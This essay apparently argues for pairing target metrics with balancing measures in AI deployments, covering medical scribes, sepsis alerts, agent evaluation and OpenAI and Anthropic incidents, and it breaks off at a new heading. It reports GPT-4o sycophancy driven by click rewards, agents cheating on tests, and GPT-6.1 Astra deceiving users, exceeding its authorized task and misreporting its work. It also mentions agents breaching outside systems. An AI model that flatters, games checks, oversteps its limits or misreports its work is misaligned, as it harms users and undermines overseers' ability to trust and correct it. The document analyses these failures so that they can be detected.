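At Gold Coast Hospital and Health Service in Australia, an AI scribe ran silently during consultations while doctors wrote their notes as usual. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* (Memon, Brand and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 pairs of notes. The AI drafts averaged 37.06 points out of 40 and the doctors' notes 34.56. The drafts were more thorough and better organized but slightly less accurate, at 4.67 out of 5 compared with 4.83. Across 18 notes, the accuracy gap totals only three points, so it could come from three notes that each lost one point. One clinician on the project team scored all the notes.

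The Veterans Health Administration gave recordings of five standardized visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 human note-takers. HealthDay's *Lower Quality Scores Seen for AI Versus Human Generated Visit Notes* (2026) reports that the AI notes scored lower. The 30 raters did not know who or what had written each note, according to UW Medicine. This comparison is stronger evidence about which notes are better under equal conditions. But the human note-takers worked from recordings, while the Gold Coast doctors were seeing patients, which could explain some of the disagreement. A hospital deciding whether to buy a scribe needs to compare the scribe's notes with those its doctors write on a normal working day.

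### Whether doctors correct the errors

The danger to patients depends on which errors remain in the note after the doctor signs it. UC Davis obtained editing data for 960 notes from the scribe's vendor. Physicians had changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes unedited. If they edited drafts with serious errors only as often as other drafts, about 60 drafts with serious errors would have entered the records unedited during the pilot. They probably edited the dangerous drafts more often, but the pilot did not measure this. A physician can also edit a note without finding its worst mistake.

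The share of words that physicians edit is a convenient balancing measure because the vendor already records it, but it can fall either because the scribe is improving or because physicians have stopped checking. Taylor therefore recommends tracking how many notes physicians edit heavily and how many they leave unedited. A sudden change in either number is a reason to read some notes, but tracking these numbers cannot replace comparing a sample of signed notes with the recordings.

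Checking also takes time, so doctors can lower their documentation time, the target metric, by signing drafts unread. One doctor in the Gold Coast trial said that checking a draft could take as long as writing the note, and another worried that busy colleagues would stop checking once they got used to the tool. Of the 43 staff who answered the survey, 47% had seen invented information in the scribe's drafts. None of the time studies separates the time saved on typing from the time saved on checking, so some of the gain may come from skipped checks that make care less safe.

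### A balancing measure that led to a fix

Before its trial, the Wisconsin health system built a dashboard that tracked how often practitioners used the scribe and whether the documentation was accurate. One measure was the accuracy of diagnosis codes, the standard labels that hospitals use for records and billing. *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* (2025) reports that this accuracy fell from 79% to 35% when the note template changed. The team redesigned the template and trained its users, and accuracy returned to its earlier level.

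The team also monitored time in notes, work outside office hours and use of the scribe. None of them shows whether a code is correct, so the problem could have continued unnoticed if the team had tracked nothing else.

The drop was so large that a small sample would have revealed it. With a baseline of 79% and samples of 20 notes, a p-chart has a lower limit of about 52%. If the true accuracy is 35%, a single sample has about a 95% chance of falling below that limit. Having professional coders read more notes would be expensive, so the hospital used a language model to audit the codes. The model's scores had a correlation of 0.97 with those of professional coders, but a model that is consistently too generous could also have a high correlation.

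The second measures looked reassuring during the trial. Professional coders helped score how well the diagnosis codes matched the documentation in 6,110 notes, half of them written with the scribe. AI-assisted notes averaged 6.87 out of 10 and the others 5.94. The trial also scored the quality of 7,966 notes, which averaged 4.44 out of 5 for accuracy and 4.57 for thoroughness. The project's toolkit assigns this scoring to an LLM judge. Afshar and Baumann give no quality scores for notes written without AI, so these averages can't show whether the scribe made the notes better or worse.

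The vendor could change the scribe without warning, so the team compared practitioners who had the scribe with those who did not on several measures over rolling two-week periods, and looked for a cause whenever the difference shifted significantly. The team saw no drift during the trial. The health system has since expanded the scribe to 556 practitioners and reduced the number who use remote human scribes from 250 to 35.

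### Longer notes and higher bills

*AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes* (Wong, 2026) reports on a study that found modest time savings and longer notes. The extra length may be useful detail, but the next doctor has to read it. If a scribe saves the note's author two minutes but adds one minute of reading for each of three later readers, the clinic loses a minute overall while its target metric improves. A study that measures only the note author's time can't detect this loss.

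The effect on bills is more contentious. US doctors earn more for visits they document as complex, and insurers measure work in relative value units (RVUs). UCSF, a university health system in San Francisco, compared 698 physicians who adopted an AI scribe with 867 who didn't. Adopters billed 1.81 more RVUs a week, a 5.8% increase. They also saw 0.8 more patients a week, so part of the increase came from additional visits. Becker's Physician Leadership's *AI scribes boost RVUs, but may increase costs* puts the gain at $3,044 a year per physician at Medicare rates. The researchers could not tell how much of the gain came from more care and how much from fuller documentation.

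The study also measured the share of claims that insurers denied and found no evidence of a rise. This is weak reassurance, because an insurer that checks whether the note supports the bill will approve a simple visit if the scribe's note makes it look complex. The Wisconsin coding score has the same limitation, since it measures whether the codes match the documentation, not whether the documentation exaggerates how ill the patient was.

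Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing* examined six health systems that had announced they were adopting AI scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of visits billed at the higher levels rose by 12 to 20 percentage points for new patients and 7 to 12 points for established ones. These figures can't show how much scribes contributed, because the analysis had no comparison group, scribes were rare for much of that period, and the billing rules changed in 2021. Trilliant's earlier national analysis had also found a similar shift in doctors' offices, emergency departments and urgent care centers.

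Trilliant Health may be right that fraud is an unlikely explanation because it would require a conspiracy across unrelated health systems. But hospitals don't have to conspire for their bills to become inflated. If several buy software that captures every billable detail, or that a vendor has tuned to increase revenue, their bills can all rise at once. Trilliant Health also says that some vendors have promoted their tools as a way to maximize payment.

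Insurers and hospitals disagree about whether AI billing tools raise healthcare costs. *Hospitals say they're losing the AI billing war* (Emerson, 2026) reports a Blue Cross Blue Shield study's estimate that AI-assisted coding added $942 million to costs through 2025. *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs* (Bruce, 2026) cites a Peterson Health Technology Institute report in which one health system gained $1,004 a month per provider. In its *Fact Sheet* (2026), the American Hospital Association calls such claims unsubstantiated and points to other causes, including an aging population. Companies that make the billing tools blame the billing system itself, according to *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* (LaPointe, 2026).

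Hospitals have little reason to choose higher billing as a balancing measure because they receive the extra income, so the measure entered the debate largely through complaints from those who pay. Digital Health Insights reports that insurers are already moving to review codes with AI and to pay some claims at a lower level. This could cancel out the hospitals' gains and start an arms race between the two sides' software.

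The recordings could help settle the dispute, if patients' privacy allows. Independent coders could listen to a random sample of visits, decide how complex each was without seeing the bill, and compare their answers for doctors with and without scribes. Unlike total revenue, this would distinguish extra care and overdue corrections from exaggeration.

### Sepsis alerts

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection that damages organs and needs quick treatment. Many hospitals use software that scans patients' records and alerts staff when a patient may have it. The target metrics are the time until a patient gets antibiotics and the share of patients who die. The main harms to watch for are false alarms, which take up staff time, and antibiotics or fluids given to patients who don't need them.

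The Epic Sepsis Model became a well-known warning about deploying AI systems without independent tests. Epic, a maker of medical record software, had already sold the model widely when outside researchers tested it. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* (Hadweh, Niset and colleagues, 2025) reports that they found a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12%. In a hospital with 100 sepsis patients, a model with those figures would flag 33 of them and raise about 240 false alarms. The false alarms also make it easier for staff to ignore the 33 correct ones.

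Newer evidence about sepsis alerts in general is more favorable. *From AUC to Action* (Kshatri, 2026) cites a meta-analysis by Kim, Ko and colleagues of 22 emergency department studies with 19,580 patients. Alerts were associated with a 19% lower risk of death and with faster antibiotics, fluids and blood tests. But the studies used different kinds of alert, and hospitals often changed other parts of their sepsis care at the same time. The result is good reason to think that programs with alerts help, but it doesn't show how much the software contributed.

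TREWS, an AI alert developed at Johns Hopkins, has the most encouraging results. In a study across several hospitals, patients whose doctors confirmed the alert within three hours had a death rate 3.3 percentage points lower than other patients with alerts, after adjustment for differences between them. Hadweh and colleagues present this as evidence that an alert can improve patients' outcomes. Kshatri more cautiously calls it an association, which seems right. All the patients had triggered an alert, so the study compared fast and slow responses, not care with and without the software. Doctors may also respond faster when a patient's condition is easier to recognize and treat.

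Another target metric in US hospitals is SEP-1, the share of sepsis patients who receive a required set of tests and treatments on time. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues, 2026) describes a program in five emergency departments that combined automated monitoring with nurses and remote specialists. Compliance rose from 68.4% to 78.3%. The study compared two periods without randomization, so other changes could have contributed.

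SEP-1 compliance can't show overtreatment, because it counts only patients who have sepsis. A patient with heart failure who sets off a false alarm and receives antibiotics and a large volume of fluid isn't counted. For patients with sepsis, the measure can reward treatment that a doctor would otherwise withhold. SEP-1 requires a fixed dose of fluid for many patients, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that strict requirements may encourage unnecessary antibiotics, or fluid for patients whose hearts and lungs can't cope with it. A balancing measure should therefore cover everyone who gets an alert, for instance by counting those who start antibiotics but turn out to have no infection.

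The time to antibiotics is also partly subjective, because somebody has to decide when the sepsis began. Nguyen and colleagues cite a study at three hospitals in which reviewers agreed on the starting time in only 36% of cases. If a hospital starts the clock when the alert appears, switching to software that alerts an hour later will make treatment look an hour faster, even though patients get antibiotics at the same time as before. Time from arrival at the hospital is a cruder measure for this purpose, but the software can't affect when that clock starts.

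Kshatri recommends that hospitals track the number of alerts, the share that are false, how staff respond, antibiotic use, and results for different groups of patients. Kshatri also recommends that hospitals decide before launch how heavy the burden of alerts can become before they pause or adjust the system. These proposals appear in a journal letter that doesn't test whether hospitals that follow them do better. Some hospitals have changed how they handle alerts to reduce the burden. In a program called Sepsis Watch, a nurse reviews the software's warnings and decides which to pass on, so that the doctor isn't interrupted every time. Nguyen and colleagues report that this approach was associated with patients receiving antibiotics sooner.

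### What developers of coding and customer-service agents track

A hospital can examine signed notes and patients' outcomes, but companies seldom publish comparable data about their AI agents. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 teams that had deployed agents and surveyed the developers of 86 systems in production or pilot use. The study, which ran from April to November 2025, describes how teams evaluate their agents but not how much harm those evaluations found. Many participants came from the researchers' professional networks, so its percentages are a rough guide to common practice among interested developers.

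Productivity was the most common reason for building an agent, which 80% of respondents cited, while 12% cited reducing risk. The teams interviewed commonly measured productivity by the total time to complete a task. Pan and colleagues suggest that this is partly because time is easy to measure, while showing that an agent has reduced risk takes much longer.

According to the paper's abstract, 74% of agents depend primarily on human evaluation. This figure comes from a survey question with only 31 respondents, who could select several methods, so it shows that about 23 of them used human checks, but not that they relied mainly on those checks. About half (52%) used LLM judges, often together with human checks.

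People who check an agent's output usually look at whether it is correct, so their checks won't show that other customers are waiting longer for staff. Finding a side effect like that requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without the agent. Only 39% of respondents compared their agent with existing software or human workers, and 26% said no meaningful baseline existed. One interviewed company had replaced a mix of human work and older software for personnel tasks, which made a fair comparison difficult.

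Software teams have an unusual advantage because they can compile an agent's code and test it within minutes. But passing the tests only shows that the code handles the cases somebody thought to test, and an agent may learn to cheat on the tests. If the target metric is how quickly a team delivers changes, useful balancing measures are the share of changes that fail after release and how much work goes into repairing earlier changes.

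A software team should count failures as well as calculate their rate. For example, a team might release 50 changes a week with two failures, then 100 a week with four failures after it adopts a coding agent. The failure rate is still 4%, but customers experience twice as many failures and engineers have twice as many to repair. This may be a good trade if the additional changes are valuable, but the team needs both numbers to judge that.

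Many teams in the interviews restricted their agents instead of waiting to measure harm. One agent that investigates software incidents can read the company's systems and write reports, but it can't change anything. Other agents work in an isolated copy of the system, and their changes have to pass checks before release. Across the survey, 68% of agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened. These restrictions prevent some side effects, but they also move work to the people who approve each step, so the time those people spend is worth tracking too.

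Some teams noticed side effects from model upgrades. A newer model could break instructions and tests that developers had built around the old one, so one team kept older models running alongside their replacements.

In customer support, the teams found that simple rules could not judge whether an answer was good. Two teams in other fields combined an LLM judge with human experts. They sent the experts every answer the LLM judged with low confidence and a random sample of the rest, which gives the experts a chance to catch false answers the LLM judged with high confidence.

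Some consequences take a long time to appear. One team's agent helps clinicians get approval from insurers, and the team learns about certain mistakes only when they cause financial losses or delay a patient's approval. Those delays would be a good balancing measure for an agent meant to save clinicians time.

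## What OpenAI and Anthropic missed in product updates

Companies rarely publish figures on the harm their AI products cause, but OpenAI and Anthropic have sometimes explained how an update made a product worse, including which tests they had run and why the results reassured them. Because each company chose which incidents to explain, the accounts are better evidence of how harm gets past testing than of how often it does.

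### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up button

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model. According to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wanted the model's default personality to feel more intuitive and work better across tasks.

OpenAI trains these updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, OpenAI scores them with several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them.

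The result was sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's early assessment, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), was that several changes in the update had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

OpenAI had four kinds of check before a launch.

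| Check | What it covered | Result for this update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed tests of math, coding, chat, personality and usefulness | Generally good |
| Expert testing | Conversations with staff who knew how the model should behave | Some testers felt that something was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly misuse by malicious users, plus high-stakes topics such as suicide | Did not block the launch |
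| A/B test | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage in a small group | Users seemed to like it |

None of these checks specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time, but it hadn't told its expert testers to look for it. Some of its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. OpenAI therefore had to weigh good figures against a few testers' unease, and it launched the update.

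The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear. That night OpenAI reduced much of the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's first message. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The reversal was quick, and the episode lasted only about five days, but 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

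The A/B test was a poor check on this update because it counted the same kind of click that training had rewarded. A model trained to earn approval will probably earn more of it, whatever else it does. The customer-service company would make the same mistake if it trained its agent to close conversations and then looked for harm by counting closed conversations. OpenAI's test also included side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, but those may favor flattering answers too. The update would probably have looked just as good in a slower rollout with the same metrics.

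### Whether a sycophancy test would have caught it

A balancing measure for flattery, chosen beforehand, would probably have revealed the problem. The risk was foreseeable because flattery is an easy way to earn a thumbs-up, and OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged it.

OpenAI could have written 500 messages in which a user proposes something unwise and counted how often the old and new versions of the model endorsed the idea. If the old version endorsed 10% and the new one 20%, the difference would be more than four times its standard error, too large to attribute to chance. Staff could read all 1,000 answers in a few days. OpenAI could have run this test before anyone outside the company used the update, whereas the company with the customer-service agent has to wait for real customers to come back.

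The test would have to cover the finished update as well as its parts. OpenAI had tested the changes individually, and each had looked beneficial. If four changes each raised the endorsement rate by two percentage points, a test of 500 messages could not reliably detect any one of them, because the standard error is also about two points, but it would clearly show the combined rise of eight points.

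Sycophancy was thus a trade-off that OpenAI could foresee but did not measure. The stakes were more surprising. OpenAI said that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus. A sycophancy test written in 2024 might have covered flattery about business plans but left out people in a mental health crisis.

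Even a bad score on a sycophancy test might not have stopped the launch, because OpenAI used its existing tests for hallucination and deception mainly to track progress, not to block releases. After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat behavior problems as grounds to block a launch, even when the A/B test looks good and the only evidence of a problem is a proxy measurement or a tester's impression. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, consider an early testing phase for volunteers, and give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

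If any tester's vague unease can block a launch, OpenAI will sometimes hold back a good update. A less disruptive response is to treat the unease as a reason to look for a missing measure. In April 2025, staff could have read a few hundred of the testers' conversations, identified what felt wrong, and counted how often it happened in the old and new versions. This might have delayed a personality update by a week, which seems a minor drawback.

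### Infrastructure faults in Claude

In August and early September 2025, three infrastructure faults made some answers from Anthropic's Claude models worse. The faults were not side effects of pursuing a target metric, so there was no particular target to pair with a balancing measure. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* describes a routing error, a server misconfiguration that corrupted some output, and a compiler bug. In its worst hour, the routing error affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

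Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), lists the longest fault as lasting from August 5 to September 4. Anthropic opened the incident in early September, about four weeks after the fault began, and thanked users for detailed reports that helped it find the causes.

Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, quotes the company's explanation of why its evaluations missed the faults. Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a task can still end well despite them. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported.

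Counting the mistakes that Claude corrects would be a more sensitive test than scoring only its final answers. Anthropic aims for the same quality on all three hardware platforms that run Claude, so it could also compare results between them. This would reveal a fault on one platform even if it barely changed the overall average. After the incident, Anthropic promised to run more sensitive evaluations in more places.

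### Three changes to Claude Code

In March and April 2026, Anthropic made three changes to Claude Code, its coding agent, that it later had to reverse or fix. Unlike the infrastructure faults, all three were intended as improvements. Anthropic published the dates of the changes and the tests they had passed.

| Change | Purpose | In effect | What got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the default reasoning effort from high to medium | Shorter waits | March 4 to April 7 (34 days) | Users found the agent less intelligent |
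| Clear old reasoning from sessions idle for over an hour | Faster, cheaper resumption | March 26 to April 10 (15 days) | The agent became forgetful and repetitive |
| Add length limits to the system prompt | Less verbose output | April 16 to April 20 (4 days) | Coding quality |

Anthropic foresaw and measured the trade-off in lowering the default effort. At high effort, the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In internal tests, medium effort made the model slightly less capable and much faster on most tasks. Anthropic judged this a good trade-off and told users about it in the product, but later called it the wrong one.

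A balancing measure correctly showed the loss in this case, but it was given too little weight. An average can make such a loss look smaller than users find it. Suppose switching to medium effort leaves the success rate unchanged on 19 tasks out of 20 but cuts it from 60% to 30% on the hardest one. The average falls by only 1.5 percentage points, but the hardest task may be the reason someone uses the agent.

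Counting how many people switched back to high effort would also have been misleading. Most users stayed on medium even after Anthropic made the setting more visible. They might have been satisfied, but people often leave defaults alone. The users who complained may not have been typical either. A better measure would be how often users have to correct or redo the agent's work, compared between people randomly assigned a medium or high default.

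Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation so that the model has a record of why it made each edit. Anthropic meant to remove the old reasoning once, when a user returned to an idle session, but a bug removed it on every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working with less and less record of the reasons for its actions.

The change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and use by Anthropic's staff. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce, and one of them hid it in most command-line sessions. Once the investigation began, finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

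Tracking the change's intended benefit might have revealed this bug, even though nobody could have chosen a measure for that exact bug in advance. Anthropic stores recently processed text so that it can be reused, and the change was supposed to reduce how much text had to be reprocessed when a session resumed. Instead, the repeated deletions meant that later requests no longer matched the stored text. Anthropic thinks this explains why some users reached their usage limits sooner. A chart of reprocessed text in resumed sessions would probably have jumped soon after March 26, although a chart of all sessions might not have shown the increase.

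### A 3% drop that the first tests missed

Under the length limits, Claude was to write at most 25 words between tool uses and at most 100 in its final response, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic knew the limits could have a downside, because its new model, Opus 4.7, tended to write a lot and the company believed this helped it on hard problems.

Anthropic tested the instruction for several weeks and saw no decline in the evaluations it ran. After users complained, it removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and tested the models on a wider range of tasks. In one evaluation, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 each scored 3% lower with the length limits, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction immediately.

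This trade-off was foreseeable, and Anthropic had the right kind of measure but not enough coverage. Detecting small losses also requires large tests. Suppose the drop was from 70% of tasks solved to 67%. A company would need about 3,000 tasks for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% level. If it ran both versions on the same tasks and their results differed on 15% of those tasks, about 1,000 would be enough.

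Adding evaluations makes a false alarm more likely, but here scores on the same evaluation fell for two models, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Removing one instruction also took little effort, so Anthropic had good reason not to wait for more data.

### Telling complaints from ordinary variation

Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March but at first had trouble distinguishing them from normal variation in user feedback. Neither its evaluations nor its staff's use of the product initially reproduced the problems. From March 4 to April 20, at least one of the three changes was in effect for 41 of 47 days, and together the changes looked like a broad, inconsistent decline.

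A control chart of complaints would have had a short baseline, because Opus 4.6 had only come to Claude Code in February. Complaints can also spread for reasons unrelated to quality, such as when a popular post prompts other users to report similar experiences.

A randomized rollout would have given a clearer answer, since a popular post would affect both groups. But Anthropic had announced the lower default effort, so some users might still have complained simply because they knew about it. The comparison would work best for changes users can't easily notice.

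Anthropic has since promised to run broad evaluations for each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt, and to keep testing the effect of individual lines. More of its staff will use the same version of Claude Code as the public. The company will use gradual rollouts and soak periods for any change that could make the model less capable. During a soak period, a change runs for a while before the company relies on it.

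These changes are sensible, but the last rule depends on somebody recognizing the risk. A team could easily have treated the deletion of old reasoning as just an efficiency improvement and skipped the extra checks. Applying gradual rollouts to every change in what the model can see would remove the need for that judgment.

### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of its alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that researchers had raised safety concerns about the model during internal testing. OpenAI had planned to release it in October for ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex.

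GPT-6.1 Astra was supposed to handle harder tasks with less help. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that it had improved on "model laziness". But it fell short on staying within its authorized task and telling users accurately what it had done. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive than its predecessor. According to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, it also went beyond what people asked without checking back for further directions.

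This trade-off was foreseeable. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, describes OpenAI as having to balance the model's greater persistence against unauthorized behavior. An agent that gives up less easily will also try harder to get around obstacles, including limits that people set on purpose. For example, a persistent agent that can't open a file might look for another account's password.

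The tests of scope and honesty therefore served as balancing measures for persistence. Honest reporting also matters for measuring the improvement itself, because if a company relies on the agent's reports to count finished tasks, an agent that exaggerates its work will seem less lazy than it is.

Unlike with GPT-4o, OpenAI found the problem before release, so it had no public version to roll back. Another difference is that concerns about deception and unauthorized behavior were enough to stop a release in 2026, whereas in 2025 OpenAI used its deception tests mainly to track progress. Jain's statement gave no scores or thresholds, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short or whether OpenAI would have stopped the release in a closer case.

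The promises made after the GPT-4o incident may have contributed to the decision, but OpenAI had other reasons for caution. Stanciuc reports that one of its agents had gained access to Australia's Medicare portal in June, and that others had breached Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, in July. The decision also became public a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, while technology companies were under pressure over the misuse of their models. The decision is therefore not strong evidence that OpenAI would stop a profitable release without outside attention.

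Those earlier breaches involved test models, so a check just before public release would have come too late to prevent them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, also describes safeguards for the stages before release. The company keeps models in isolated environments during research, then tests their alignment and monitors them closely when its own staff start to use them.

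## Whether paired measures catch proxy gaming

To expose proxy gaming, a second measure has to depend on the real goal in a way that gaming the first measure does not also satisfy. It also has to stay out of the reward, whether the optimizer is a training process or a team under pressure. The clicks in OpenAI's test of the GPT-4o update met neither condition.

The customer-service company's return rate can expose false assurances but not needless refunds, because customers who get a refund don't come back, whether or not the agent solved their problem. It can expose false assurances only if enough of the misled customers come back. Suppose 50 conversations a week end in a false assurance. If 40% of those customers come back, returns rise from 40 to 60 a week, and the p-chart will probably give an alarm within two weeks. If only 10% come back, returns rise to 45, and even a CUSUM chart will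 take about 15 weeks on average to give an alarm.

Keeping a measure out of the reward is also hard, because a measure that works well attracts attention, and eventually somebody proposes paying people to improve it. This happened to hospital readmissions, the usual balancing measure for shorter stays.

### When readmissions became a target

The US Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program cuts Medicare payments to hospitals where too many patients return within 30 days. MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, gives the program's history in its *Mandated report* (2018). Congress created the program in 2010, and penalties began in October 2012 for excess readmissions of patients with heart attacks, heart failure or pneumonia. The maximum penalty was 1% of a hospital's base payments at first and later rose to 3%. In 2018, 81% of hospitals faced a penalty, which averaged $217,000.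 One excess readmission for heart failure cost a hospital almost five times as much as the original admission.

Between 2010 and 2016, readmission rates fell by 3.0 percentage points for heart attacks, 2.2 for heart failure and 1.7 for pneumonia, compared with 0.7 for conditions outside the program. MedPAC concluded that the program was responsible for part of the decline.

However, the program counts only inpatient stays. A hospital can also keep a patient "under observation", often in the same ward with the same staff, and bill the stay as outpatient care. Such a stay doesn't count as either a first visit or a return. *Accounting for the Growth of Observation Stays* (Sabbatini, Joynt-Maddox and colleagues, 2022) recalculated the rates for nearly nine million hospital stays with observation included. The fall in readmissions for the three conditions shrank from 1.48 points to 0.66. On the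 official count, readmissions fell 0.35 points more for these conditions than for others, but that difference disappeared when observation stays were included.

Most of the rise in observation stays probably wasn't gaming. *Medicare's hospital readmissions reduction program and the rise in observation stays* (Wright, Parrish, Sabbatini and colleagues, 2023) found that observation's share of stays rose by 1.8 points for the conditions that carried penalties and 1.7 points for a comparison group. Hospitals also had little to gain, because moving a patient from inpatient to observation status can cut the payment for that stay by more than 75%. Wright and colleagues think payment audits are a likelier cause. Auditors were challenging short inpatient stays at the time, and in 2013 they identified nearly $3.65 billion in overpayments. MedPAC also found that observation stays offset only a small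 part of the fall in readmissions.

Gupta (2021), in *Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals*, compared hospitals that faced stronger and weaker incentives, and attributed two-thirds of the fall in readmissions to the penalties. Better care explained about half of the decrease, and the rest came from hospitals admitting returning patients more selectively. This selectivity isn't necessarily harmful, since some of those patients may not have needed to be admitted, but the program wasn't meant to reward it.

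A measure can therefore become misleading even if nobody cheats. Sheehy, Locke and colleagues (2023), in *Health care policy that relies on poor measurement is ineffective*, report that the program misses nearly one in five returns to hospital for the conditions it covers. They also cite a study in which total returns rose once researchers included observation stays and emergency visits. A count of all returns would have revealed the problem whether its cause was gaming, audits or a change in medical practice.

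### The dispute over deaths

A count of all returns can't show whether the patients whom hospitals turned away came to harm, but a count of deaths might. Khera, Dharmarajan and colleagues (2018), in *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality*, call mortality a balancing measure to readmission. The table shows how each second measure should change under three ways of lowering the readmission rate.

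| How the hospital lowers its rate | All returns, including observation and emergency visits | Deaths after discharge |
|---|---|---|
| Gives better care after discharge | Fall | Stay level or fall |
| Records a return as an observation stay | Stay level | Stay level |
| Sends home a returning patient who needs a bed | Stay level | May rise |

Researchers disagree about whether deaths rose. *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality Among Medicare Beneficiaries* (Wadhera, Maddox and colleagues, 2018) compared four periods of two and a half years, two before the program's announcement and two after. Among heart failure patients, deaths within 30 days of discharge rose by 0.27 percentage points from the first period to the second, by 0.49 points from the second to the third, and by 0.52 points from the third to the fourth. For pneumonia, the increases were 0.04,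 0.26 and 0.44 points. Most of the additional deaths were among patients who had not been readmitted, which fits the worry that hospitals were keeping out people who needed care.

But Wadhera and colleagues also counted deaths within 45 days of admission, and these did not rise significantly compared with the earlier trend. If people who would once have died in hospital now die soon after going home, deaths after discharge rise even though total deaths do not. Wadhera and colleagues therefore called for further research before anyone blamed the policy.

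Khera and colleagues used much the same data and tested whether the monthly death rate began to rise faster when the program was announced or when penalties started. They found no significant change at either point. Deaths after discharge for heart failure had been rising since 2007, three years before the program existed.

The disagreement about pneumonia is partly about the baseline. Wadhera and colleagues found that deaths were almost flat before 2010, which makes the later rise look like a change. Khera and colleagues found that deaths were already rising by 0.005 points a month, or 0.15 points over two and a half years, so a later rise looks more like a continuation of that trend.

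For heart failure, Khera and colleagues found no clear evidence of harm, but they did not rule out harm of the size that Wadhera and colleagues reported. They estimated that the death rate was rising by 0.004 points a month before the announcement and by 0.010 points a month after it. That difference could easily be chance, but their confidence interval also includes a difference of 0.015 points a month, which would add 0.45 points to the death rate after 30 months.

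Two other findings favor the program. Gupta found that the penalties reduced deaths from heart attacks. MedPAC found that the combined rate of deaths in hospital and afterwards, adjusted for how ill patients were, fell for all three conditions from 2010 to 2016. The raw death rate for heart failure rose, but admissions per person fell by 14%, so the patients still admitted were probably sicker. The adjustment relies on the diagnoses hospitals record, and MedPAC accepts that some of the apparent increase in illness may reflect more thorough recording.

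A large overall increase in deaths seems unlikely, but a small one among heart failure patients remains possible. The data from Wadhera and colleagues include about 320,000 heart failure stays a year, so a rise in mortality of a quarter of a percentage point would mean about 800 more deaths a year. Mortality was a sensible balancing measure because sending a sick person home doesn't improve it. But the program began almost everywhere at once, without a randomized comparison group, and millions of records could not make up for that.

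A measure also needs to be more accurate when payment depends on it. Chopra, Ryan and Hoffman (2026), in *Hospital Readmission Reduction Program Penalties for Hospitals With High Medicare Advantage Penetration*, studied differences between hospitals' patients that the program doesn't adjust for. Correcting for them would shift $284 million to $297 million in penalties between hospitals every year. A hospital can tolerate such a bias if it only compares its readmissions with its own past and the bias stays constant, but not if the bias costs it money.

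### Other ways that performance measures go wrong

Li and Evans (2022), in *Incentivizing performance in health care*, listed 48 unintended consequences of managing health care by scorecards, targets and penalties. They drew on 41 papers and interviews with 147 people involved in cancer and kidney care in Ontario. A few are good, such as pride in high scores and new working relationships.

Four of the bad ones were the most common in the papers, and each calls for a different kind of second measure:

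- Tunnel vision means neglecting whatever nobody measures. The team needs a measure of the neglected work.
- Measure fixation means pursuing the number instead of its purpose. The team needs a measure closer to the purpose.
- Gaming, in Li and Evans's narrower sense, means deliberately changing behavior to look better, for instance by choosing easier patients. The team needs to measure what happened to the patients whom staff avoided.
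- Misrepresentation means altering the data. The team needs figures from a source that the people under pressure don't control.

The people interviewed in Ontario had different complaints, most often about paperwork, scores that ignored local circumstances, low morale, and programs whose priorities contradicted each other. Every additional balancing measure makes at least the paperwork worse. But the interviews are weak evidence that gaming was less of a problem than paperwork, because the interviewer worked for the agency that ran the scorecard, and it is easier to complain to that agency about forms than to admit to gaming.

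An AI agent has no morale to lose, but it may find shortcuts that nobody on the staff would have thought of.

### Right answers without the required checks

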